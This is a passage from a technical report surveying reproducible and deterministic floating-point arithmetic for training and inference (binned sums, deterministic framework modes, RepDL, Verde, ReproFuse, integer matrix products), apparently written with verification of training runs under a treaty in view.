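Binned summation takes about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations per number, while ordinary summation takes one floating-point operation. Ahrens and colleagues expect binned summation to take only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. They base this on timings that Demmel and Nguyen published in 2015 for very similar algorithms, and did not time the new version. Exact summation can have even lower overhead. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) cites an overhead of 8% for ExBLAS's summation method on 512 cores and less than 2% on 16.

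The extra work adds so little time because a processor summing a long list uses each number only once and spends most of its time waiting for memory. It can do the extra arithmetic during that wait.

In a matrix product, by contrast, any extra operation adds to the running time. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations on only 2n² input numbers, so the processor uses each number n times, and a well-written routine keeps the arithmetic units busy throughout. An ordinary routine handles each term with one fused multiply-add, whereas binned summation needs a multiplication and about twelve further operations. The operation count alone suggests a slowdown of around ten times, though Ahrens and colleagues give no timings for matrix products.

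Reproducible sums also need more memory, which is a problem because fast routines work on one block of the result at a time and hold all of its running sums close to the arithmetic units. A block of 64 × 64 running sums takes 33 kilobytes in 64-bit format and 197 kilobytes with six-word binned accumulators. Iakymchuk and colleagues stored each long accumulator in 76 words, which would bring the same block to 2.5 megabytes.

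Iakymchuk and colleagues found that a correctly rounded matrix product took up to 12 times as long as an ordinary 64-bit product on an NVIDIA Tesla K20c and up to 16 times as long on an AMD Radeon HD 7970. They considered a factor of ten reasonable and thought further tuning could achieve it. But they compared their routine with an ordinary one they had written themselves, not with NVIDIA's faster library, so the slowdown relative to that library would have been greater. Both GPUs also predate matrix units, so the figures don't include the speed lost by giving those up.

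### Intel's reproducible mode

Chipmakers have offered narrower guarantees. Intel's Math Kernel Library has a mode called Conditional Numerical Reproducibility, which returns the same bits from run to run if all calls come from a single executable file and the number of computing threads stays the same (Intel, 2023). A strict mode, added in the library's 2019 version, makes BLAS results independent of the number of threads (Intel, 2020). For GPUs, Intel's *Developer Guide* limits the guarantee to the same GPU or two GPUs with identical product names. The basic mode thus provides run-to-run invariance, and the strict mode adds layout invariance across the threads of one machine. The GPU guarantee does not cover two parties with different chips.

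Iakymchuk and colleagues found that Intel's mode made large sums 85% to 93% slower and matrix products three to four times slower, while Ahrens and colleagues put the slowdown at no more than a factor of two. Both assessments concern older versions of the library. Ahrens and colleagues add that NVIDIA's BLAS library is reproducible by default because it adds numbers in a fixed order, but that it has the same limits as Intel's basic mode.

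### Augmented operations in IEEE 754-2019

New instructions could reduce the work needed for order-independent sums. The 2019 revision of IEEE 754 recommends augmented addition, which returns both the rounded sum and the exact rounding error. IEEE gives reproducible reductions as one of its uses. Augmented addition breaks ties toward zero, so the rounding direction does not depend on whether the running total is even or odd, and the program no longer has to change the last bit of each number. With three bins, splitting a number and adding its slices normally takes seven floating-point operations and three bitwise ones. According to Ahrens and colleagues, augmented addition would reduce this to three operations if a chip performed it as one instruction, or five if the chip needed two instructions.

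Ahrens and colleagues note that a different tie rule produces different slices and possibly a different sum. If only one side's chips had the new instruction, the other side would have to imitate its tie rule in software. Matrix products would still be slow even with the instruction. Riedy reports a test that imitated augmented addition with two instructions on Intel's Skylake processors. The test program multiplied matrices in double-double arithmetic, which represents each number as the sum of two 64-bit numbers. The imitation nearly doubled the program's speed, but only to about one nineteenth that of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

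### The MOM6 ocean model

MOM6, an ocean model that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) helps to develop, has used an order-independent sum in practice for years. The method comes from Hallberg and Adcroft, who work at NOAA. It represents a real number r by a set of 64-bit integers a₀, …, a₅:

r = Σ aᵢ · 2^(46(i − 3)), for i = 0 to 5.

Each integer holds 46 bits of the number, leaving 17 bits for carries and one for the sign. The model can therefore add as many as 131,071 such sets, integer by integer, before it has to carry. At the end it performs the carries, gives all six integers the same sign so that each sum has only one representation, and converts the result back to floating point. Unlike binned summation, the method uses a fixed range of magnitudes, from about 3 × 10⁻⁴² to 3 × 10⁴¹. That suits physical quantities, whose rough size the programmer knows in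 advance.

Hallberg and Adcroft timed 24,000 sums of 64,800 numbers each on a Cray XT6 supercomputer. On 72 cores, the reproducible sums took 21.1 seconds and ordinary ones took 0.98. On 648 cores, the gap narrowed to 8.1 seconds versus 2.22, because communication between processors, which took about as long with either method, made up more of the total. With 72 cores, collecting all the numbers on one processor and adding them there would have taken nearly an hour. The extra time for reproducible sums was almost undetectable in a complete climate model, which computes few global sums.

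*MOM6 Self Consistency* reports that, with these sums, MOM6 gives identical results for every number and arrangement of processors. This is layout invariance in a large working program, but not hardware invariance. Ward, Hallberg and Adcroft accept that answers may differ between processor makes, compilers and mathematical libraries (*The MOM6 Development Cycle*, 2023). Ward gives an example in which two versions of a standard library return different last digits for a term containing the sine of 48 degrees.

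### What carries over to training

If the prover's chips combined their partial gradients as binned numbers or sets of integers, the verifier could reproduce the total without a record of the prover's layout. The partial sums would also have to be order-independent, because each chip's share of the batch affects how it groups the terms.

The communication overhead would be higher than in an ocean model, which sends only a few integers per processor for each global sum. Training needs a separate sum for every parameter. For Open-1B's 1.6 billion parameters, one set of partial gradients in FP32 takes 6.4 gigabytes. Six-word accumulators would increase the data each chip exchanges to about 38 gigabytes, unless the designers found a more compact form.

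Matrix products, which make up most of the computation, are the larger obstacle. Binned summation requires correctly rounded additions and access to each intermediate result. A matrix unit returns only the finished sum and may not round correctly, so binned summation would have to run on the chip's slower general-purpose units. The reproducible library OzBLAS instead builds on the chipmakers' own fast routines, according to *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments*.

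Chips can differ in ways other than the order in which they add. For example, some produce subnormal results and others replace them with zero. Ahrens and colleagues recommend ending the lowest bin at the smallest normal number so that both kinds get the same sum. Their remedy does not cover chips that also treat subnormal inputs as zero, and they exclude differences in compilers and mathematical functions. Compilers are a practical difficulty in the current effort to move MOM6 to GPUs, which has to preserve the model's results bit for bit. In *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models*, jorgeg94, a contributor to that work, complains of compilers that make changes without reporting them.

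Short number formats make exact sums much easier, provided that their exponent range is also narrow. The 16-bit format of IEEE 754 has five exponent bits, and 40 binary places cover all its values. A program can therefore add at least 8,192 such numbers exactly in an ordinary 64-bit floating-point variable, and more in a 64-bit integer, so Ahrens and colleagues advise against bins for this format. Products span twice the range, so a dot product needs 80 places plus room for carries. BF16 also has 16 bits, but it has the exponent range of FP32, so a long accumulator for its products would need 522 places, almost as many as the 554 for FP32. Four-bit formats have the smallest range, and in *CertiSum* Rhyner and colleagues use exact summation to train in 4-bit arithmetic on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

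## Deterministic modes in training software

Most developers who want repeatable training use a deterministic mode, which leaves the chip's rounding unchanged and tries to make the chip add the same numbers in the same order every time. They rarely use exact sums. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks for building and training neural networks, both have a deterministic mode. A framework divides a training step into operations and runs each one on the chip with a program called a kernel. It often has several kernels to choose from for the same operation, and they may add numbers in different orders.

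### What the settings do

PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) describes several settings that a developer has to combine. Fixed seeds make every run draw the same random numbers, including in the processes that load data. A second setting makes cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, always select the same algorithm for convolutions, the main operation in image networks, instead of timing several and keeping the fastest.

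That algorithm may still add numbers in an order that varies between runs. In *Determinism in Deep Learning*, a talk about NVIDIA's work on TensorFlow, Riach (2019) traced such variation in convolutions to atomic additions. A deterministic kernel can avoid them by storing each thread group's partial sum separately and then adding the partial sums in a fixed order.

PyTorch's broadest determinism setting uses deterministic kernels wherever PyTorch has them. If an operation is known to be nondeterministic and has no deterministic alternative, the setting stops the program with an error. In the documentation's examples, the setting selects a deterministic kernel for multiplying batches of sparse matrices by dense ones on a GPU, but raises an error for adding values into chosen positions of an array. A milder form of the setting prints a warning instead and lets the program continue with the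 nondeterministic kernel.

A deterministic mode can fail if a kernel varies unexpectedly. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that a language model run twice in the same process on NVIDIA's GH200 chips gave identical bits at only 30% of positions, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix it. The cause was cuDNN's attention kernel, and every position matched once that kernel was disabled. According to PyTorch's documentation, the kernel's forward pass is deterministic, and the strict form of the setting disables the kernel anyway. The experiment may therefore have used the milder form, or a release that behaves differently.

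### The conditions attached

The vendors explicitly limit their reproducibility guarantees to particular hardware and software. PyTorch's documentation states, "Completely reproducible results are not guaranteed across PyTorch releases, individual commits, or different platforms." Results may also differ between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. For TensorFlow, Riach's guarantee holds only for the same number of GPUs, GPU architecture and way of distributing the work, and the same versions of the driver, the framework, cuDNN and CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform). AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, the guide to its Primus training software, likewise makes seeded reproducibility depend on the "same hardware/software".

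Software versions matter because the developer's code does not fully determine how additions are grouped. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chipmaker's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may regroup additions that it treats as safe to move. Sometimes the driver does this last translation when the program loads, so a driver update can change the exact results of a program that nobody has edited. Riach investigated differences that appeared once every few thousand steps, at random places in the network. They disappeared after a driver update, though he could only guess at the cause.

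The number of GPUs matters even when each GPU is deterministic. In Riach's tests, two GPUs gave repeatable results without further changes, as expected, because a + b equals b + a in floating-point arithmetic. With more than two, the results varied. Horovod, the library that combined the gradients, grouped them as they became ready, and the order of addition appeared to change at every step. Riach had to switch off this grouping to make the results repeatable.

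### Early measurements of the cost

In 2019 Riach reported a 6% loss of speed on a single GPU, for a model that detects objects for self-driving cars. Later measurements showed that one model says little about others. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, timed 100 training steps on three NVIDIA GPUs, with TensorFlow's deterministic settings on and off. They used ten standard image networks and a small test network whose convolution filters ranged from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives GPU time in deterministic mode as a multiple of the usual time:

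| GPU | Ten standard networks | Test network, smallest to largest filter |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 1.01 to 2.11 | 2.84 to 7.46 |
| V100 | 1.01 to 1.85 | 1.29 to 2.41 |
| T4 | 1.01 to 1.96 | 1.17 to 1.96 |

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the narrow range of kernels available in deterministic mode, which prevents the software from picking the fastest. The P100, the oldest of the three GPUs, slowed down the most. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover image networks on single GPUs from the 2010s. They also show that variation between runs is not inherent in fast chips. Google's TPUv2, an accelerator designed to execute in a fixed order, produced models of identical accuracy on every run once the seeds were fixed.

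For language models, attention is the harder operation to make deterministic, because its backward pass commonly uses atomic additions. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. Much of the loss comes from parts of the chip waiting their turn to add. *DASH* schedules the work to fit the prescribed order of additions, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800.

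### Kernels whose results do not depend on batch size

Even with deterministic kernels, a language model may answer the same question differently when the number of other requests in the batch changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause of varying answers. Willison, a software developer, quotes their finding that a forward pass usually contains no atomic additions, while "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies".

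LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how batch size affects the exact bits of a result. A kernel divides a long sum into blocks to use the whole chip, and the best division depends on how much other work there is, so a larger batch can change the size and order of the blocks. Cankaya found that only the dimensions of the batch mattered. Changing the text of the other requests never altered the first request's result.

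He and colleagues replaced the kernels for matrix products, attention and normalization with batch-invariant ones. According to *Detent* (2026), the new kernels use a single configuration for every matrix product and a fixed block size for attention. They gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B.

Yang and colleagues report that these kernels lose about 20% of matrix-product throughput compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's version of BLAS, while Rhyner and colleagues list a total running time of 1.6 to 2.1 times the usual. The figures seem inconsistent, but the first covers only one operation. Losing 20% of throughput makes a matrix product take 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long. Even if the whole model slowed down by that factor, the total would be only 1.25 times the usual, so most of the remaining slowdown must come from attention, other kernels or the serving program.

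Later work supports that explanation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the original overhead as about 61.5%, which matches the factor of 1.6, and reports that the developers of SGLang, another serving program, reduced it to about 34%. They combined the kernels with CUDA graphs, which let the GPU run a recorded sequence of kernels without waiting for a separate instruction to start each one. The two figures come from different serving programs, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much of the overhead tuning can remove.

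These kernels solve a problem in inference. Training also sums gradients over the batch, so a training system must fix the order of additions in the backward pass too.

### Deterministic training of large language models

According to *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the engineers who trained Google's language model PaLM in 2022 could resume from any checkpoint and reproduce the same results bit for bit, but only by tightly controlling the entire hardware and software stack.

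*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for training and inference. DeepSeek wanted results to match bit for bit across pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. Its engineers replaced cuBLAS, which is not batch-invariant, with their own library, DeepGEMM. In most cases, they also stopped splitting the long sums in a matrix product across different parts of the chip, and they tuned the kernels to recover the lost speed.

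To compute attention in the finished model, they wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One processes a whole sequence on a single multiprocessor, one of the many units in a GPU. The other spreads each sequence over several multiprocessors when too few sequences remain to fill the chip.

In the backward pass, each multiprocessor now collects its share of the attention gradients in its own buffer, and a later step adds the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V4's expert sub-networks are on different chips and receive tokens from many other chips at once, so each sending chip fixes the order of its tokens beforehand and writes to a separate part of the receiver's memory. In one matrix product with only 24 outputs, DeepSeek still had to split the sums to use the chip well at small batch sizes. Its software stores the partial sums separately, then adds them in a fixed order.

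DeepSeek's own assessment is that the performance overhead is "minimal" and that its matrix products match or beat the usual split kernels in most major cases. For Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models on many GPUs, Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% from an October 2026 NVIDIA post, for training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. That is far below the worst cases for individual kernels, partly because a slow kernel affects the total only in proportion to its share of the running time. The 2% is also the overhead for a limited guarantee. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, Megatron Core provides run-to-run invariance but no invariance to how the GPUs divide the work.

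### Why laboratories want identical bits

The main commercial motive for deterministic modes is debugging. Zhou and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance that trained a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, the size of the gradient triggered an alarm. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without finding the cause, which was a faulty kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of the gradient for the model's token table. The loss at first differed from that of a correct run by only about 0.00001.

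OpGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, finds such errors by comparing two runs that should perform the same computation. It records a fingerprint of the data going into and out of each main operation, and looks for the first operation where the two runs differ in any bit. Before the comparison, it fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums, so any remaining difference is strong evidence of a fault. Engineers used OpGuard to trace the corrupted gradient in about 15 minutes.

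ByteDance's engineers used the tool on 20 difficult cases in production and estimated that diagnosis took minutes instead of days. Zhou and colleagues also tested it with the controls on nondeterminism removed, accepting differences of up to 0.00001 instead of requiring exact matches. The tool then located the first faulty operation in only 10 of the 20 cases. With a tolerance of 0.001, it did so in 7. These cases involved bugs rather than deliberate cheating, but the results support the treaty argument that a tolerance can hide small deviations.

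OpGuard also found 21 machines that silently produced wrong results despite passing the chipmakers' health checks, so an honest prover can have faulty hardware without knowing it. This count doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of machines tested.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to make training software deterministic. One program uses the model to generate text, and another trains the model on that text using the probability of each token. If the programs round differently, they compute different probabilities, and the model in effect learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used serving program, made the two programs' results match bit for bit while training Qwen3 1.7B. The model earned a lower reward when the programs used different kernels.

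### What the modes leave open between different chips

A laboratory can satisfy all these motives with one model of chip, which is why deterministic modes have improved without leading to a common arithmetic. If the prover and verifier used the same GPUs and software and divided the work in the same way, an existing mode could give them exactly matching results, with an overhead as low as the 2% reported for Megatron Core.

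Some systems provide partial layout invariance. Rhyner and colleagues list TBIK, which produces the same bits regardless of how many GPUs share each matrix product, at an overhead of 22% to 63%. EasyScale allows the number of GPUs that share the batch to change at an overhead below 1%, but this rises to 236% for image networks when the bits must also match across different types of GPU. *NVIDIA CCCL 3.1 Adds Floating-Point Determinism Controls for GPU Computing* (Bishop, 2026) describes three levels of determinism that developers can now choose for reductions, such as sums, in one of NVIDIA's programming libraries, but a training run also depends on matrix products and many other operations.

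None of these modes gives identical bits on chips from different makers. PyTorch runs on both NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs, but its deterministic setting selects a repeatable kernel for each platform without making the arithmetic the same on both. The verifier often cannot copy the prover's order of additions because, as Yang and colleagues note, closed libraries such as cuBLAS do not fully disclose it. Even a published order would not be enough where the makers' matrix units round differently. Libraries such as RepDL, Verde and ReproFuse therefore prescribe one order of additions for every chip.

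## RepDL, Verde and ReproFuse: one fixed order of additions on every chip

Fixing one order of additions takes less computation than making the result independent of the order. In *RepDL*, Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) judge the order-independent methods behind ReproBLAS and ExBLAS too inefficient for deep learning. Their Microsoft Research library, also called RepDL, replaces PyTorch's operations with versions designed to return the same bits on any CPU or GPU.

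### RepDL's two rules

RepDL's first rule is that every basic operation must return the correctly rounded result. These are arithmetic, the square root, and functions such as the exponential, the logarithm and the sine. According to Microsoft's *RepDL*, the page that hosts the code, dividing by 10 or taking a square root in PyTorch can give different bits on different devices, even in deterministic mode. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for both, but software doesn't always use the instructions that provide it.

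The second rule is that every other operation must combine the basic ones in a fixed order. By default, RepDL adds the terms of a long sum one after another. It also offers pairwise summation, which lets more cores work on the same sum by adding neighbouring terms, then neighbouring sums, and so on. The two methods round differently, so RepDL gives them different names. It also gives different names to different ways of computing the same formula. Batch normalization, for example, can divide (x − μ) by √(σ² + ε) and then multiply by w, or divide w by the root first and then multiply by (x − μ). The two are mathematically equal but not equal in floating point. Calling a RepDL operation by name therefore fixes its order of operations.

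A parallel chip can add each sum's terms one at a time and still keep its cores in use, because a neural network has many sums to compute at once. Xie and colleagues point to layers of ResNet-50, an image network, that need 802,816 separate sums per image. An NVIDIA A100 has 6,912 cores for ordinary arithmetic, so each core can compute whole sums.

RepDL switches off compiler options that reorder expressions, but it lets the compiler replace a multiplication and an addition with a fused multiply-add. A treaty standard would have to specify which operations are fused, since two compilers might fuse different ones.

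Microsoft's example for RepDL trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits and prints a hash of the trained parameters, which should be the same on every device. Microsoft describes RepDL as non-production research that covers only some of PyTorch's functions, and it supports only FP32. Xie and colleagues call the slowdown mild without giving figures.

### Rounding an exponential correctly

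A program normally computes an exponential with a polynomial. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) lists three sources of error: the polynomial only approximates the function, the chip rounds while evaluating the polynomial, and the program rounds the result to the final format.

The final rounding is the difficult step. Suppose a program must give an answer to three digits and has computed 1.23500, with an error of at most 0.00001. The exact value might be 1.234996, which rounds to 1.23, or 1.235004, which rounds to 1.24. The program has to compute more digits, and the next few may be zeros too. Numerical analysts call this the table maker's dilemma, because there is no general way to know in advance how many digits will be enough. *The table maker's quantum search* (Morrison and Kourtis, 2026) gives an FP32 number near 0.617 whose sine is so close to a rounding boundary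 that the program needs at least 45 accurate bits to round it correctly to 24. For exponentials of 23-bit fixed-point numbers between 0 and ln 2, *Efficient, arbitrarily high precision hardware logarithmic arithmetic for linear algebra* (2020) reports that 42 bits or more are needed.

The dilemma is manageable for short formats such as FP32, which has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns. A computer can try every input to a function of one variable and find the one that is hardest to round. The programmer then knows how accurate the polynomial has to be. A 64-bit floating-point number has a 53-bit significand, which is more than precise enough even for the sine above, so a program can often compute the function in 64-bit arithmetic and round once to FP32.

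Correct rounding appears to add little computing time. In a discussion hosted by Openwall (2022), a developer compared two FP32 exponentials. The correctly rounded one needed a polynomial of degree five, while degree three was enough to keep the error below one unit in the last place. The developer expected no significant slowdown in this format. Correct rounding in 64-bit arithmetic used to be much slower. CORE-MATH (2022), a project that writes correctly rounded functions, cites an older library in which the slowest 64-bit exponential took 6,500 times as long as the average one. A later library, tuned to the known hard cases, cut the ratio to 6.6.

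CORE-MATH (2023) reports that by 2022 the project had written FP32 versions of every mathematical function in the 1999 C standard. GNU's widely used C library had 21 correctly rounded FP32 functions by February 2025, according to a Zimmermann message quoted in FreeBSD's *Time to evaluate the CORE-MATH project?* (2025). The mathematics is settled, but those libraries run on CPUs, and a training system also needs GPU versions.

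The parties would also have to specify the format in which rounding takes place. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) gives an example in which a correctly rounded FP32 value of 10ˣ, rounded again to BF16, differs from the exact value rounded directly to BF16. Either procedure would work as a canonical rule if everyone used the same one.

### How Verde settles a dispute

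While RepDL is meant to give consistent results, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) is meant to catch cheats. *Verde* comes mainly from Gensyn, a company that builds tools for sharing machine-learning work among computers whose owners don't trust one another. In Verde, a client pays two or more providers to run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

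With two providers, the procedure works like this:

1. **Compare the final hashes.** If they match, there is no dispute.
2. **Find the training step.** Each provider sends hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first that differs, and both providers rerun the segment before it, this time with 20 checkpoints inside that segment. They repeat this until the segment is a single step. Four rounds would be enough for a run as long as Open-1B's, and each provider would recompute less than 6% of the run.
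3. **Find the operation.** A training step is a graph of operations, such as matrix products and parameter updates. For each operation, the providers hash a record of what it does and of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation whose records differ.
4. **Decide who is wrong.** If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the declared program. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

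A provider can't change its account halfway through, because the checkpoint hash in the second stage already covers the records it has to reveal in the third. Recomputing one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof of correct training offers the strongest guarantee of the alternatives, but it takes far more computation. Arun and colleagues cite one that takes about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 125 million parameters.

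All this depends on operations being bit-identical across chips. If two honest providers ran ordinary software on different chips, their records would probably first differ at one of the early matrix products, and the referee would have to decide which provider was at fault there. The referee, perhaps using a third kind of chip, might get bits that match only one provider's or neither's, so an honest provider could lose the dispute.

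Under a treaty, the prover and the verifier could take the providers' places, and a neutral body could act as referee. To recompute a disputed matrix product, that body would need only the two matrices, not a whole checkpoint. But Verde's referee knows the program, the initial parameters and the training data. A state that wanted to keep these secret would have to give the referee hashes of them and reveal individual pieces when needed to settle a dispute.

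### What the reproducible operators cost

Verde's operators come from a library called RepOps, which follows RepDL's approach. Computing a matrix product takes three nested loops. Two of them run over the rows and columns of the result, and the chip can run their steps in any order or all at once. The third adds up the products for one entry, and RepOps always adds them in the same order. According to Gensyn's *Internals*, which documents a later version, a kernel can divide the result into different blocks on different chips, but it must divide each sum into the same blocks on every chip.

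Arun and colleagues timed RepOps against PyTorch with NVIDIA's optimized kernels. The table shows the extra running time, so 100% means twice as long:

| Task in FP32 | T4 | RTX 3090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix products | about 35% | 60–70% | not reported |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), inference | 74% | not reported | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | not reported | 312% |
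| Llama 1B, inference | 218% | not reported | 58% |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | not reported | 67% |
| Llama 8B, inference | not reported | not reported | 98% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 126% |

The matrix figures are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Arun and colleagues give two different ranges for the overhead on large matrices, under 30% and 30% to 60%.

The overhead was higher for small matrices, at around 200% for 256 × 256 products. Such a product has 65,536 independent sums, several times the number of cores on these GPUs, so having more sums than cores is not enough to keep a chip busy. DistilBERT performed poorly partly because it relies on operations that the programmers had not yet optimized. The T4's smaller and slower memory limited Llama 1B.

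Both sides of the comparison used FP32, which large-scale training rarely uses. The 67% overhead for training Llama 1B on an A100 is therefore what a fixed order of additions adds to training that already runs in FP32.

The 2025 version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time, but Donaghy and colleagues used a later, expanded version to train Open-1B on 48 GPUs. Gensyn's documentation says that reproducible inference gives the same bits however many GPUs share the model's layers, and that a growing number of operators on Apple's chips match the CPU results byte for byte. But *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, Gensyn's page for its inference software, warns that version 0.8.0 may not reproduce some results recorded with earlier versions. The package also contains proprietary components. A treaty could hardly rely on software with either problem, so it would need a written rule that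 stays the same when the software changes and that each side can implement for itself.

### ReproFuse's four rules

Additions can follow a fixed order and still run in parallel. When a language model answers 32 requests at once, each matrix product has only 32 rows, which is often too little work to fill a large GPU. Fast libraries then split each long sum into segments and distribute them across the GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes ReproFuse, which makes this split the same on every GPU. ReproFuse stores parameters in BF16, converts them to FP32 inside the chip and follows four rules. Cooper and colleagues switched off one rule at a time and measured the effect on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. They tested nine matrix shapes, or only the six with smaller batches when the rule mattered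 only for those.

**ReproFuse uses only ordinary IEEE arithmetic.** It does every multiplication and addition with the standard fused multiply-add, outside the matrix unit. With the matrix unit in TF32 mode, which shortens the inputs to about three decimal digits, none of the nine shapes gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The A100 and L40S agreed every time because they use the same matrix instruction, but the H100 uses a different one. This rule is easy to break by accident. Cooper and colleagues had turned TF32 off in PyTorch, but kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, still used it unless it was explicitly disabled for each operation.

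ReproFuse chooses its version of the kernel from the dimensions of the matrices alone, without automatic tuning. An automatic tuner picked the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the nine matrix shapes. For the eight shapes that real models use, ReproFuse's choice was slower than the best version found by a median of 1.4% and at worst 21.9%.

ReproFuse splits long sums into segments, and the number of segments depends only on the length of the sum. A common rule of thumb bases the number on how many processors the chip has, which would have given 2 segments on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100 for the same product. ReproFuse adds each segment in sequence and then adds the segment totals in a fixed order. When Cooper and colleagues instead added the totals in whatever order the segments finished, 50 runs on one GPU usually gave 50 different results. The fixed order gave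 one result and was slightly faster in the median case. It was also 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as not splitting the sums, except for the model's very wide output layer.

ReproFuse computes the same bits for a request at any batch size up to 64. At 65, the software switches to a different kernel and the bits change. A verifier who replayed a large batch in smaller pieces could therefore get a mismatch even if nobody cheated. The canonical rule would have to fix the batch dimensions as well, or use one order of additions for every batch size.

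### Seven shapes on three GPUs

Cooper and colleagues tested the complete set of rules by giving the three GPUs identical inputs for seven matrix products of different shapes. ReproFuse returned the same bits on all three GPUs for all seven. With NVIDIA's cuBLAS, also computing in FP32, the A100 and L40S disagreed on all seven shapes, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. Where two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the entries differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

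Differences that small rarely change a model's output. Across three models and four sets of test questions, FP32 arithmetic with cuBLAS produced different text on different GPUs for at most 0.51% of the questions. With ReproFuse, the text differed for only one question across the twelve combinations of model and test, and all three GPUs gave the same final answer to it. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention kernel on the H100. ReproFuse did not prevent it because it covers only the linear layers (the matrix products with the model's parameters) and leaves attention and normalization to other software.

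A hash comparison would have failed far more often than a text comparison. The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely next tokens. This gap was identical to the last bit on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. Matching text is therefore weak evidence of matching arithmetic, and one uncontrolled kernel is enough to make the arithmetic differ.

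ReproFuse also does no training, so it has no backward pass or gradient sums. All three of its GPUs come from NVIDIA. Cooper and colleagues argue that the method should carry over to any chip with a correct fused multiply-add, but say that testing it across vendors is still an open problem.

### Giving up the matrix unit

RepDL, RepOps and ReproFuse all depend on every chip rounding each addition in the same way, because a fixed order doesn't give identical bits otherwise. Ordinary FP32 instructions meet this condition, but floating-point matrix units don't, and software can't change their internal rounding. A standard that relies on a fixed order therefore has to prohibit training on those units.

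NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 trillion FP32 operations a second outside the matrix unit and 1,979 trillion BF16 operations inside it. The second number assumes sparsity, meaning that half the entries in one matrix are zeros in a set pattern that lets the unit skip them. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) says to halve such figures for ordinary matrices, which leaves 989.5 trillion:

989.5 / 67 ≈ 14.8.

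Leaving the matrix unit gives up about 93% of the chip's peak BF16 throughput. The same calculation for the other formats gives:

| Arithmetic on the H100 | Peak, trillion operations a second | Multiple of FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, outside the matrix unit | 67 | 1 |
| TF32, inside | 494.5 | 7.4 |
| BF16, inside | 989.5 | 14.8 |
| 8-bit floating point, inside | 1,979 | 29.5 |

The older A100 has a similar gap. NVIDIA (2022) lists 312 trillion operations per second for it in BF16 and 19.5 trillion in FP32, a factor of 16. The shorter the format that laboratories train in, the more speed they would lose by going back to FP32.

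These are peak rates, and real programs reach only part of them. Cooper and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown when they compared ordinary FP32 instructions with the matrix unit's TF32 mode. The FP32 instructions took 2.4 times as long in the median case for small batches and 5.6 times as long for long prompts, whose large matrix products are more like those in training. A training step also includes work that doesn't use the matrix unit. If matrix products took 70% of an ordinary BF16 step, and they alone slowed down, by the full factor of 14.8, the whole step would take about 10.7 times as long.

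Integer arithmetic can still use the matrix unit, because adding integers involves no rounding. The H100's unit multiplies 8-bit integers at the same peak rate as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

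## Integer arithmetic and the Open-1B training run

Gensyn trained Open-1B with a mixture of integer matrix products and the fixed-order floating-point operations of its RepOps library.

### Exact sums and the overflow limit

The 8-bit integer format, int8, holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. A matrix unit multiplies int8 numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator, which holds whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. As long as the running sum stays in range, every addition is exact, so the order of the additions cannot affect the result.

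Quantized networks, which store their numbers as small integers, often leave out −128 to keep the range symmetric. The largest possible product is then 127 × 127 = 16,129, and the longest sum that is certain to fit has

⌊(2³¹ − 1) / 127²⌋ = 133,144 terms.

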